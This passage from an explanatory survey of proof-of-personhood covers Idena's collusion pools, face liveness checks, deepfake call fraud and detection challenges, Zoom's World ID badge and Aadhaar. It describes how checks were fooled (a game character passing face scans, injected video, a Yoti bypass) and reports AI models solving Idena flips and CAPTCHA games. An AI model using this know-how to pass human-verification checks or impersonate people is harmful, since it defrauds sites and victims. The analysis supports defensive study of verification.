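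The 40% probably underestimates the share of accounts that operators controlled. Another 84 pools, with 21.5% of the accounts, were too small for the researchers to examine, but the low balances in their wallets suggest that their operators also cashed out regularly.

It is less certain that all of these participants were uninformed, since someone might sensibly give a key to a trusted operator to save trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues reply that they found no advertising for such a service, no legal disputes and no customer complaints, which would be strange if thousands of people had made this choice. The two largest known operators, with about 14% of all accounts, also admitted paying people to take the tests. This is good evidence that the operators were employers and not just bookkeepers. It is weaker evidence of what each worker understood, because nobody interviewed the workers.

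### Sybil resistance and collusion resistance

A scheme is Sybil-resistant if one party can't appear as many people. It is collusion-resistant if many real people can't gain an unfair advantage by acting together or on one person's orders. Idena did well on Sybil resistance, since a different person had taken the test for nearly every account, but three operators were collecting almost a quarter of the rewards.

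Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that filtering out bots leaves the harder problem of people who follow someone else's directions like bots, and that this problem can't be separated from collusion. A blockchain records payments but not the agreements behind them. A family that shares a node and an operator who employs strangers can produce the same transactions. To tell them apart, a network would have to know what each person understood and agreed to, which would mean watching everyone's private dealings.

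This claim is convincing for software that reads only the transactions. But the researchers told many of the pools apart using chat messages, pool sizes and a lot of manual work. This was possible partly because the operators had no reason to hide, and the researchers expect future operators to be more careful.

Idena's voting rule also shows that a network can limit collusion without judging anyone's motives. Each pool had one vote, however many accounts it contained, so in May 2022 the large pools had 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Accounts outside any pool had 89% of the votes. The rule worked because operators wanted the cheaper node more than they wanted votes. If votes had been worth more, an operator could have kept the accounts separate so that they looked like independent people.

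### Was it Idena's fault?

Some of the causes were particular to Idena. It paid cash to every account, so every account was worth controlling even if the operator had no website to attack and no ticket to resell. It paid the same amount everywhere, which was a small sum in rich countries but many times the local wage in others. Running a node was a nuisance, but large operators could do it more cheaply, and the 2021 change widened the gap.

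But people also rent out their ability to pass a check when the scheme pays them nothing, as paid CAPTCHA solvers do. Renting requires only that the proof be worth more to the buyer than to its holder, and that the holder can pass the check while the buyer uses the result. Idena's rewards guaranteed the first condition for every participant. A credential that only opens comment forms would attract fewer buyers, so operators would probably not end up controlling 40% of such credentials.

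Ohlhaver and colleagues argue more broadly that the problem is systemic, citing the resale of iris-based World ID accounts and abuses at another scheme, Proof of Humanity. Resale is a simpler problem than renting, since the buyer pays once and the seller is no longer involved. They suggest that a scheme that stops resale may then have the same problem as Idena, because paying people for their time becomes the next cheapest option. That is plausible, but Idena is the only network they examined closely, and it never had more than 15,778 accounts.

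### What the project changed

In March 2022 Idena's developers proposed paying part of the rewards in proportion to each account's stake raised to the power of 0.9. In an example from *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022), an account with 100 coins earns 3.35 coins per round and one with 100,000 earns 1,680, so a thousand times the stake brings about 500 times the reward. In July the project applied the same formula to the rewards for running nodes. *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) estimated that this would almost quadruple the share going to solo participants and cut the largest pools' share by about a third, because those pools cashed out their coins instead of staking them.

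By June 2023 the giant pools had disappeared. *IIP-11* (midenaio, 2023) credits the new rewards, and acknowledges that one operator had run up to 1,400 accounts using low-paid workers with little interest in or awareness of them. The network had also shrunk to 1,639 accounts, roughly a tenth of its peak. The coin's price had been falling since before the reforms, and that decline would have driven operators away anyway, so the new formula may be only partly responsible.

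The reforms gave up some of Idena's original equality. Since the 2023 change, votes from accounts with a stake below a threshold, then 323 coins, no longer count. Of the 1,639 accounts, 861 fell below it, though most of these had already lost their vote because they were new or belonged to a pool. midenaio's reason for the threshold was that somebody could still capture the network by paying people to take the test and run separate nodes, although the project has advertised itself as "puppet-resistant".

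### AI models and flips

Idena's team expected flips to resist AI because solving them takes common sense as well as object recognition. Plesner and colleagues tested this on 11,674 old flips. People had answered 95.3% correctly, where "correct" means agreeing with the majority. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 77.9% using written descriptions of the pictures, and a combination of 15 models scored 85.2%. Guessing would score 50%. Idena's pass mark over ten tests was 75%, so even those models were good enough to threaten the scheme.

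The pools had also made the puzzles easier. Their staff produced flips in bulk from a few templates, such as a person waking up, and midenaio (2022) warned in *IIP-7* that AI could learn to solve such flips.

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleared all 48 stages of *I'm Not a Robot*, a game of CAPTCHA puzzles, as Financial News reported in *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026). The game is not Idena's test, but a model that can clear it would probably solve flips about as well as people do. An operator would then not need to hire anyone. The shared starting time would not prevent this, because a program, unlike a person, can take the test for a thousand accounts at once.

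## Face liveness checks for age and identity

A website can also check whether a visitor is human by looking at them. In July 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, began scanning faces in Britain to comply with the Online Safety Act. According to PinkNews' *Discord users must complete face or ID scan this month* (2026), users could either let another company's software film their face and estimate their age, or send a photo of a government ID with a matching selfie.

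By the end of that month, people had passed the face scan by showing it a video game character. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* reports that this worked on both Discord and Reddit, and TechRadar's *Gamers are getting around Discord's new UK age verification tools* cites PC Gamer for the same result on Discord. In April, while Discord was still testing the scan, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) had written in *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* that he looked forward to videos of people fooling it with disguises.

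The character looks like a grown man, so the software may have estimated his age quite well, but it accepted a picture on a screen as a living person. A face scan may have to establish whether somebody is there, how old they look, and whether their face matches the photo on a document. A liveness check covers only the first, testing whether the face belongs to a person who is present now or is a copy. If the liveness check is wrong, the other two results are useless.

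### Passive and active checks

A passive liveness check analyses a picture or short video without asking the user to do anything. It looks for signs of a copy, such as paper grain or screen glare. An active check gives the user an instruction, such as turning their head, and checks the response.

An active check is a form of challenge-response, and it stops a printed photograph because a photograph can't move on request. Users had to open and close their mouths for Discord's check and move their faces for Reddit's. The game character passed because the player could make it do both.

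An instruction like this is a weak challenge compared with a nonce. The ticket site's five-digit number had 100,000 possible values, but software can reliably recognise only a few facial movements. An old video of Alice may well show her opening her mouth. Unpredictable instructions would make old videos less useful, but they wouldn't help against a moving image that someone controls in real time.

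### In front of the camera and behind it

Showing the game character to the camera was a presentation attack, in which the sensor captures a copy of a person, such as a photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds false data directly into the software behind the camera. The European standards body CEN defined this type of attack in a November 2024 specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Under its definition, the attacker replaces the sample that the user gave at the sensor with a different one before the software extracts the features it will compare.

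For a replay attack, injecting a recording works better than showing it on a screen. If Mallory holds up a tablet showing a video of Alice, the camera may pick up the tablet's edges and reflections. An injected recording has none of these because it is data that a camera captured from a living person, so a passive check that looks for signs of a screen won't find any. Mallory doesn't need AI to inject a recording, although AI tools can also produce new video of Alice doing whatever an active check asks.

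The main international standards, the ISO/IEC 30107 series, cover only what an attacker physically presents to the sensor, so a product can do well in those tests and still be vulnerable to injection. CEN wrote its specification to fill this gap. It separates defences that detect false data entering the system from those that detect something wrong with the picture itself, and it rates an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and access it requires. The specification is provisional for three years, and CEN planned to ask its members after two, about now, whether to make it a full European standard.

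Defence is hardest in a web browser, because the code that captures the picture runs on the visitor's own computer. In *Papers, Please*, Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) examined the code of Yoti, a British company that checks ages for websites. They got Yoti's system to accept a substituted image, and this still worked on the version current in February 2026. In Georgia Tech's web summary of the study, also titled *Papers, Please*, the researchers say they know of no way to achieve Yoti's security claims without hardware that certifies each image, which browsers usually can't request. Yoti objects that the researchers published the bypass without giving it a chance to fix the problem.

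Resisting injection can conflict with protecting privacy. Discord said in April 2025 that its supplier's face scan ran on the user's device, so nobody collected biometric data. This protects privacy better, but the check then runs on equipment owned by the person being checked. Running it on a company's server makes it harder to tamper with, although the server can still receive a false video, and the company gets images of every user's face. Using hardware to certify the image would help in both cases. It would also shut out people with unapproved phones or software, as Google's new requirement for reCAPTCHA does to some Android users.

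### Two error rates

Laboratories test defences against presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3. They count two kinds of mistake:

- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of attacks that the system takes for genuine users.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine users that the system takes for attacks.

Detectors typically give each attempt a score and accept those at or above a threshold *t*. Let *G*(*t*) be the share of genuine users who score below *t*, and *A*(*t*) the share of attacks that do. The system refuses *G*(*t*) of genuine users and accepts 1 − *A*(*t*) of attacks. Raising *t* can only increase both *G* and *A*, so the system stops more attacks but also refuses more genuine users.

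Suppose that genuine users score 80 on average and attacks score 40, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10:

| Threshold | Genuine users refused | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 70 | 15.9% | 0.1% |

No threshold makes both errors small. Only a better detector can do that, by moving the two sets of scores further apart.

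A small error rate can also affect many people. If a scan wrongly refuses 1% of ten million honest users, it turns away 100,000 people. If 10,000 attackers also try and the scan accepts 7% of them, it lets in 700 and stops 9,300. About 91% of the people it refuses are then honest, so a site that treats a refusal as a sign of fraud would be wrong most of the time.

Letting people try again solves part of this, since someone who failed because the room was dark can turn on a light. But Mallory can try again too, and if each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, he would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, which also means that a person whose face confuses the detector may fail every time.

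### Eighteen systems in Maryland

The newest independent test of face liveness is a track of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security and other federal agencies held at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025. The results came out in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), a company that took part, the test covered 18 systems, 645 volunteers of varied backgrounds and three smartphone models. The testers used three classes of attack: printouts and screens, masks and cut-out photos, and methods that need special hardware or more money. Six systems were active and 12 were passive. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the active systems worked with live people rather than previously collected images.

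The department set two standards for each measure, a minimum called a threshold and a stricter goal. The threshold for refusing genuine users was 5%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives these results for three of the stronger systems:

| System | Type | Genuine users refused | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | under 0.5% | 1.7% |
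| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| An entry called PAD-A 2 | Active | 6% | 0% |

PAD-A 2 stopped every attack but refused about one genuine user in 17. Paravision's system did better than Idemia's on both measures. The trade-off between them applies when one detector's threshold is moved, so one detector can still beat another on both. Paravision's system was also faster, at 2.3 seconds against 23.

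Eight of the 12 passive systems kept refusals of genuine users within the threshold, but only Paravision's kept accepted attacks within it. Paravision says the next-best passive system accepted about eight times as many attacks as its own, which would be roughly 14%. The results are consistent with sellers setting their systems to avoid annoying customers, but don't show how each seller chose its settings.

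A liveness check can stop sophisticated attacks and still miss simpler ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from the company Aware blocked every attack in the most elaborate class. But the system exceeded the overall limit on accepted attacks, so it must have accepted some simpler ones.

The department published its results under code names, and sellers could choose whether to identify themselves. Those that did well had more reason to do so, and most of the sellers with the weakest results are unknown. The test covered only presentation attacks, so a good result is not evidence that a product resists injection attacks.

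Sellers' own figures are less useful. FaceTec, which makes face-scanning software, told the US standards agency NIST that its product had "successfully defended against over 150,000 Bounty Program attacks", in which outsiders try to beat the software for a reward. This figure counts only failed attacks, so it doesn't show what share succeeded. It also doesn't show how varied the attempts were, since one person may have tried the same thing a thousand times, or how many genuine users the same settings would refuse.

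Uploading an identity document is the usual alternative to a face scan, but document-checking software did worse in the same Rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the only system that refused fewer than 1% of genuine documents accepted 13.8% of false ones. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of false ones. A site that offers both methods is only as secure as the weaker one, because Mallory can choose which to use.

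### What NIST requires, and whom it can't stop

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also called SP 800-63-4, set rules for companies and agencies that establish who somebody is before giving them an account with a US federal service. They don't apply to age checks on sites like Discord, but they show what a demanding customer asks for. For remote face checks, a service must:

- accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks, in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3;
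- match a face to the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and fail to match the right person at most once in 100;
- perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for everyone together, so that an overall error rate of 0.6% allows at most 0.75% for a group;
- have an independent body test its software periodically, and publish the results.

An earlier draft would have allowed 15% of attacks, according to a passage FaceTec quoted in its comments. Seven percent is still a loose limit for a single defence, and NIST tells services to use others too, such as checking for stolen phone numbers. The biometric rules limit how often a face match may fail, but they set no separate limit on how many genuine users the liveness check may reject. A service could therefore meet the 7% limit by setting a strict threshold that turns many honest people away.

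NIST requires services to guard against injected video by looking for signs that it didn't come from a real camera and analysing it for forgery. It recommends but doesn't require verifying the camera or the device, and it sets no limit on the share of injected videos that may succeed. It says that all forms of remote identity checking, including video calls with a human examiner, are in some way vulnerable, and that even liveness checks and live capture of documents can't deal with every case. Criminals also use forged video in ordinary business calls.

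None of this stops a relay, because in a relay the person is real. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of someone who submits their identity documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer. Alice believes she is applying for a job, while Mallory opens an account in her name. Her face is live, her document is genuine, and the two match. The listed remedies are separate from the face check. Staff can learn to notice signs of coercion, and the service can send a notice to an address it has already checked or offer to see people in person.

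A notice helps Alice if Mallory tricked her, but not if he paid her to complete the check. The table of threats omits people who knowingly complete a check for someone else. For an age check, a teenager may not need to pay anyone, since he can ask an older brother to look into the phone. Georgia Tech researchers observe that protections on the device don't prevent an adult from cooperating, willingly or not.

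Tennessee's age law limits one such favour to a 60-minute session, after which websites must check the visitor's age again. The brother would have to repeat the check every hour, but so would every adult visitor. The law also requires companies to keep at least seven years of anonymised records of the checks, while most states with such laws require them to delete personal data afterwards.

### People whom the scan refuses

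Liveness checks refuse some genuine users more often than others. In an earlier round of Homeland Security tests, before the Rally, the active systems refused between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* gives the active systems' error rate as 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. In the 2025 Rally, some active systems again had higher error rates among older users, according to Paravision, which sells a passive system.

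NIST's limit on differences between groups covers sex, age and skin tone but doesn't mention scars, facial paralysis or other facial differences. A scan that always failed for one person in a thousand would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but it would permanently shut out 10,000 of ten million users. Fingerprint readers, which India's Aadhaar identity system uses, can fail people with worn fingertips in the same way.

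NIST describes trusted referees, human staff who can help such people through the process by other means. It lists disabled people, older people, homeless people and children among those who may need one. But it only recommends that a service provide referees, and a site outside the federal system may not have any.

Many other people could pass a check but choose not to take it. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that offered 1,635 adults access to R-rated content while concealing its real purpose. When people only had to tick a box stating their age, 99% did so, but only 23% to 27% completed methods that used a government identity document. People who badly want to reach a site would probably put up with more than volunteers in an experiment, but the gap is so large that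 requiring identity documents must turn many adults away.

### One supplier and two large customers

Since 2022, twenty-five US states have passed laws requiring websites with sexual content to check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, partly reasoning that the companies doing the checks "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy". To find out who these companies are, Minocha and colleagues loaded the front pages of the million most popular websites in August 2025. They did so as if from Texas and Georgia, which had such laws in force, and from New York, which didn't. They could compare about 780,000 sites across all three states.

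Researchers found age-checking companies on 1,650 sites from Georgia, 1,602 from Texas and 619 from New York. Yoti was on more than 60% of these sites in Georgia and Texas. In New York it was on only 45 sites, and the most common company was ID.me, which the researchers suspect was verifying identity rather than age.

This concentration seems to come mainly from two customers rather than from Yoti's general popularity. Of the 991 sites with Yoti in Georgia, 701 appear to belong to Hammy Media, a large operator of pornography sites, and another 214 to a second operator, Multi Media. Together they would account for 92% of Yoti's sites there. Yoti can still see requests from hundreds of sites, so the effect on visitors' privacy is much the same. But its share could fall sharply if either customer changed supplier.

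Most of the sites that the laws seem to target had no visible check. Among sites that label themselves adults-only, the software detected a check on 13.8% in Georgia and 14.2% in Texas. These figures are too low, because the software looked only at front pages and missed some checks even there. When the researchers inspected 200 of the labelled sites by hand, they found checks on 48 (24%), of which the software had detected 32. A teenager refused by one site therefore has many others to visit.

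Minocha and colleagues also found that Yoti collected more than it needed to establish an age, including browser and device details that could identify a visitor later. Some of the data went to other companies, such as those that work out where an internet address is located, process card payments or validate documents. When people proved their age with a credit card, the payment company Stripe also learned which site they were trying to visit. Yoti told the researchers it has fixed this, but they haven't confirmed the fix.

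Yoti disputes the study and has asked for a retraction. It denies sharing users' facial images with other companies and has invited the universities to send an independent expert to inspect its systems. By June 2026 the universities hadn't publicly answered the invitation, and Yoti was taking advice on legal action, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti presses universities for evidence, weighs legal action over age assurance paper*. The researchers could see only what happens in the visitor's browser, not on Yoti's servers, so their evidence is stronger on what Yoti collects than on where all of it goes. Separately, Spain's data protection authority has fined Yoti €950,000. Yoti is appealing and is withdrawing its identity app from the country in the meantime, according to Burt (2026) in *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*.

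Users also depend on the security of companies they may never have heard of. In April 2025 Discord said that its age check deleted identity documents after verification. In October the technology site Techdirt reported that a Discord partner had leaked users' government identity documents. In September 2026 Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, reported a far larger breach at another verification company. It exposed 153 million scans of driving licences, and intruders had had access for more than a year. Stolen scans can also be used in replay attacks because they show genuine documents belonging to real people, who can't change their face or date of birth as they would a password.

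In February 2026 Discord announced that it would apply teen settings to every account worldwide until it had reason to think the owner was an adult. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Discord expects to identify most adults without a scan, using software that infers their age from the age of their account, their device and their activity on the service. Everyone else would have to show their face or a document to lift the restrictions. Fewer people would then hand over a photograph, but Discord would be judging everyone by their behaviour, much as reCAPTCHA v3 does.

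## Live calls: the Arup fraud and challenges to the caller

People on a video call usually check each other's identity themselves. They see a colleague's face, hear a colleague's voice and assume that the colleague is there. In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, made that assumption and sent about HK$200 million to fraudsters.

Fortune (2024) puts the loss at $25.6 million. An email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain had invited the employee to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. Within a week he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and he discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

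Hong Kong police said everyone in the meeting except the victim was a fake. According to the news site HKFP (2024), the fraudsters had found YouTube video and audio of the people they were impersonating and made the footage before the meeting. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature, says the employee and the fraudster therefore never interacted in the meeting. The fake officer gave his instructions, left on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that the fraudsters also held one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, so they may have spoken to some of them live.

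The group meeting worked like Mallory's copy of "I am here", because the employee accepted footage made earlier, which could not have answered a question, as evidence that a person was present now. It wasn't strictly a replay attack, because the real officer had never said those words. The case is now commonly cited to argue for software that detects live face swaps, although the police account of the meeting describes nothing live. In May 2024, three months after the police had publicised the fraud, an employee of another company attended a similar meeting of nearly 30 minutes and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million.

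*GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) cites a person in China who sent $620,000 to someone using a live fake to impersonate a friend on a video call.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Passive deepfake detection works like a passive liveness check, but looks for traces of synthesis in a call. A common measure of a detector is its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine recordings it flags equals the share of fake ones it misses.

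In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played genuine and synthetic speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it with microphones. They used 109 loudspeaker-microphone combinations, six languages and four speech generators, and collected 132.5 hours of recordings. They call this a replay attack, although the speech the attacker replays is itself fake.

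All six publicly available detectors tested did worse on the re-recorded files. The researchers then retrained the best design on five different datasets. The best version had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. Nearly all the extra mistakes were missed fakes. Depending on the generator, the detector caught 82% to 100% of fakes in the original files but only 41% to 66% after re-recording. It still recognised about 98% of genuine speech.

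Müller and colleagues think the drop occurs because re-recording removes the faint traces that detectors rely on. Background noise doesn't explain it, since adding artificial noise to the original files changed the share of fakes caught by at most about three percentage points. When they trained the detector on speech altered to sound as if it had passed through the same rooms and equipment, the equal error rate fell to 11%. A bank wouldn't know what room or equipment a fraudster was using, so its results might be worse.

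Even a perfect detector would show only how a sound was made. A recording of the real officer's voice would pass, because the speech is genuine. Müller and colleagues point out that synthetic speech helps people with speech impairments. The detector would flag a caller who used it for this reason, even though they were on the line.

### Asking the caller to do something

Another defence is to ask the caller for something that a live fake reproduces badly. A face-swapping program finds the impostor's face in each frame, replaces it with the target's and blends in the edges, ideally at least 15 times a second. It works best on views like those in its training data, which often show an uncovered face looking towards the camera. If the caller has to turn away or put a hand over their mouth, the program may not show the action, or the hand may fade into the cheek. The task must also be unpredictable,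 like a nonce. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed sending such tasks to suspicious callers, and argued that this puts the defender "one step ahead of the attacker".

For GOTCHA, Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 people doing eight tasks, such as turning their head, putting on sunglasses and pressing a finger into their cheek. They used three programs to make fakes of each person from the others' videos, which brought the collection to 56,247 videos. They asked 43 viewers to rate samples from a set of 150. The ratings had an AUC of 88.6%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing would give 50%.

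Mittal and colleagues also wrote a scoring program that reached 80.1%, while two established detectors scored 50.0% and 53.7% on the same kind of material. But the program compared each fake with a genuine video of the same person doing the same task, which someone taking a call would not have.

Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to voices in *PITCH*. They recorded 100 people reading sentences normally and while doing 20 tasks, such as whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth or talking over music. From these recordings they made 1.6 million fakes with a program that converts one person's voice into another's. With the ten tasks that proved useful, an automated score had an AUC of 88.7%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary speech.

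The researchers also chose a harder set of recordings, half of them fake, and compared different ways of deciding:

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who saw the software's verdict | 79.4% |
| People, with the software overruling them when it was more confident | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 87.7% |

People deferred to the software in 45% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, but also in 30% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. The researchers still prefer to keep people involved, partly because a bank can't undo hanging up on a genuine customer. When people and software shared the decision, they judged ordinary speech correctly 88.4% of the time, which is better than their average with the challenges and hard to reconcile with the other results.

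### Newer fakes

Results like these go out of date quickly. PITCH retested nine tasks from *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), an earlier system for audio calls, and found that six no longer worked against a newer voice converter. GOTCHA trained a stronger face-swapping program for about three weeks on more varied footage. The program handled several individual tasks well, especially those that involved covering the face, but a series of four tasks still exposed it in under a minute. It needed a lot of footage of its target, which is usually available only for celebrities, though executives who often speak in public may also have enough online.

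Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers and two current face-swapping programs. A detector that had never been trained on either program scored the video while the volunteers did various tasks. Its AUC was as follows:

| Task | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Changing expression | 87.1% | 92.4% |
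| Moving the head | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Covering part of the face | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Two tasks at once | 93.2% | 86.7% |

Covering the face with a hand had been the most effective task in GOTCHA, but against the second program it worked less well than asking the caller to sit still. This may be because the program can keep a hand visible in front of the swapped face, but Firc and colleagues didn't test it without this feature. No other difference from sitting still in the table exceeds its margin of error, so the table doesn't reliably rank the tasks.

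The evidence for a series of random tasks is stronger. Across whole sessions, AUC was 87.8% while the volunteers sat still and 98.8% over the five to nine tasks that followed. The complete system, which also required callers to finish every task in time, accepted 2 of 72 fakes and refused 4 of 36 genuine sessions.

Fakes were also slower, with median times to complete a task of 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two programs, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine callers. Timing the responses loosely resembles distance bounding, but people's speeds vary so much that time alone gave an AUC of only 73.2%. The fakes' times also include the time the attacker's computer took to produce the video, which better equipment could shorten.

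Hong Kong police advise asking a suspicious caller to turn their head and watching for anything abnormal. Head movement helped somewhat against both programs, but the study used software to look for the flaws. An employee on a call with someone who seems to be their boss may well miss them.

### A badge on Zoom

In April 2026 Zoom announced a check that asks participants to prove they are present, instead of trying to detect fakes. It uses World ID, a credential people get by having a device called the Orb photograph their face and irises. The check was first called Deep Face, and since October Zoom's business customers have been able to use it as World ID for Zoom.

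The check compares three pictures: a live selfie taken on the user's phone, a frame from the Zoom call, and the signed photograph from the Orb, which is stored on the phone. If they match, a badge appears on the participant's video. A host can require the check before people join or request one during the call. Zoom (2026) says that it receives no personal data and that the confirmation happens on the user's device.

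The frame from the call serves the same purpose as the site's address in Alice's signed message. Without it, the selfie would show only that Alice was holding her phone somewhere. But the proof doesn't cover her voice, because the check analyses video and not audio, according to World's announcement on Business Wire. The selfie also depends on a liveness check, which can make errors.

Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that a single check keeps the badge active for 24 hours, and that an employer can extend this to 30 days. For most of that time the badge shows only that someone passed a check earlier, so relying on it is a milder version of the Arup employee's mistake. In Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*, Matt Moynahan, who runs the rival security company GetReal, criticises the system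 for verifying people at only one point in time. A company can ask for a fresh check before a large payment, but someone has to remember to request it.

A missing badge is even harder to interpret. The person may be a fake, or may not want an iris scan. World is offering to put Orbs in its customers' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse. In Hong Kong, the privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning in May 2024.

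### A real person under someone else's control

As with face scans, Alice passes all of these checks if she is really there, even if Mallory is threatening her from behind the camera, or paying her to sit through a job interview and telling her what to say. The GOTCHA paper considers a related case in which a job applicant helps an impostor by providing plenty of footage of their own face and the answers to personal questions.

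In November 2026 the identity-checking company Veriff announced *Presence Verification*, which it says can verify that a person is taking part "without external influence". A camera might show a second person in the room, but it can't show a threat made before the call. None of these checks can establish that a real chief financial officer is entitled to order a payment, or that nobody has deceived him.

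### Callers who fail the challenge

A PITCH task takes about six seconds, and a GOTCHA task takes 10 to 15. Most PITCH volunteers said they would be willing to do the tasks. The 25 people who rated GOTCHA's video tasks were least willing to stick out their tongue or shine a flash at their face in an online meeting. A caller who needs a bank to unfreeze an account has less choice about doing these tasks than a volunteer does.

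Some people can't do the tasks or do them differently, and the way PITCH calculates its score shows what may happen to them. The score is

*M* = ⅓ × [(1 − *C*) + *W* + (1 − *R*/5)]

where *C* is 1 if the software thinks the caller did the task and 0 if not, *W* is the share of the sentence's information that is lost when software transcribes it, and *R* is the estimated sound quality on a five-point scale. For the 87.7% result, the researchers treated any score above 0.25 as a fake.

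A caller who does the task, loses no words and has a sound quality of 4 scores 0.07. But someone who can't whisper has a *C* of 0, which adds 0.33 to their score, so the software flags them however clear their speech is. If the transcription software loses 60% of a caller's words because it handles their accent badly, their score is 0.27, which is also above the limit. The software that sets *C* was right only about 84% of the time on people who weren't in its training data.

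The PITCH paper acknowledges part of this problem and suggests adjusting the threshold for people with known speech impediments and collecting more varied speech, including lisps. But a bank can adjust the threshold only if it already knows who is calling or if callers disclose a disability before proving who they are, and an impostor could claim to have one.

Video tasks have similar drawbacks. Somebody with limited movement may not be able to cover an eye or turn far enough, and a blind person can't follow instructions that appear only on the screen. Treating a slow response as a sign of a fake also penalizes people who move slowly or have a poor connection. Firc and colleagues' volunteers were between 24 and 51 years old and from one broad ethnic group, so the 4 refusals in 36 sessions are a poor guide to how often the system would refuse other people.

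### Calling back

The Arup employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office, and he could have done so before the first transfer. Calling back works because the person who receives the request chooses which number to call. Mallory controls any call he starts, but he would need control of the officer's phone to answer a call to the number in the company directory. The number therefore has to come from somewhere other than the suspicious message. Nobody has to perform a task or scan an iris, and a deaf colleague can confirm the request by text message, using a number the company already has.

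The main drawback of calling back is delay. Hong Kong is eight hours ahead of London in January, so an employee who got the request in the morning might have had to wait until the afternoon. That is a nuisance for a routine invoice, but reasonable before a transfer of several million dollars. Calling back doesn't help if Mallory has taken over the officer's number, or if the officer is acting under threat.

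Calling back is also less practical for strangers and large organisations. PITCH argues that calling back and asking personal questions are often enough when someone imitates a relative's voice, but that banks, insurers and government agencies need something faster because together they handle millions of calls a day. An employer interviewing a new applicant may have no number except the one the applicant gave.

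## Aadhaar: stored fingerprints and people refused

An employer who has never met an applicant could rely on an authority that has met them, and India has built the largest such authority. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) records residents' fingerprints, irises and faces and gives each person a 12-digit number called Aadhaar. By August 2025 UIDAI had issued about 1.42 billion numbers, and other organisations had used them for more than 130 billion identity checks, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025).

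UIDAI is the kind of central authority that Douceur thought necessary against Sybil attacks. It compares each applicant with everyone already enrolled, so that nobody should get two numbers. Everyday checks are easier, since they only need to establish whether the person at the counter is the one who enrolled under a given number.

### A fingerprint at the counter

Suppose Alice lives in an Indian village and wants to withdraw cash. Under the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System, a local agent can pay her on her bank's behalf. She gives her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a reader, and the agent's equipment sends both to UIDAI. The server finds the record for that number and compares the new scan with the fingerprints stored there. If they match, she gets her money. IANS's *Aadhaar-based cash deposits jump 42-fold in four years, RBI report shows* (2026) reports that people made between 550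 and 630 million withdrawals this way in each half-year from 2022 to mid-2026. Many ration shops make a similar check before they sell subsidised grain under the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme.

Unlike the private key in Alice's phone, a finger gives nearly the same answer every time, and whoever handles the scan holds the answer.

UIDAI's technical specification *Aadhaar Registered Devices* (2022) explains that the first generation of readers, called "public devices", passed the fingerprint scan to the bank's or shop's software, which then encrypted it. Encryption protected the scan on its way to UIDAI, but the software could have kept a copy before encrypting it.

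### The same scan, 397 times

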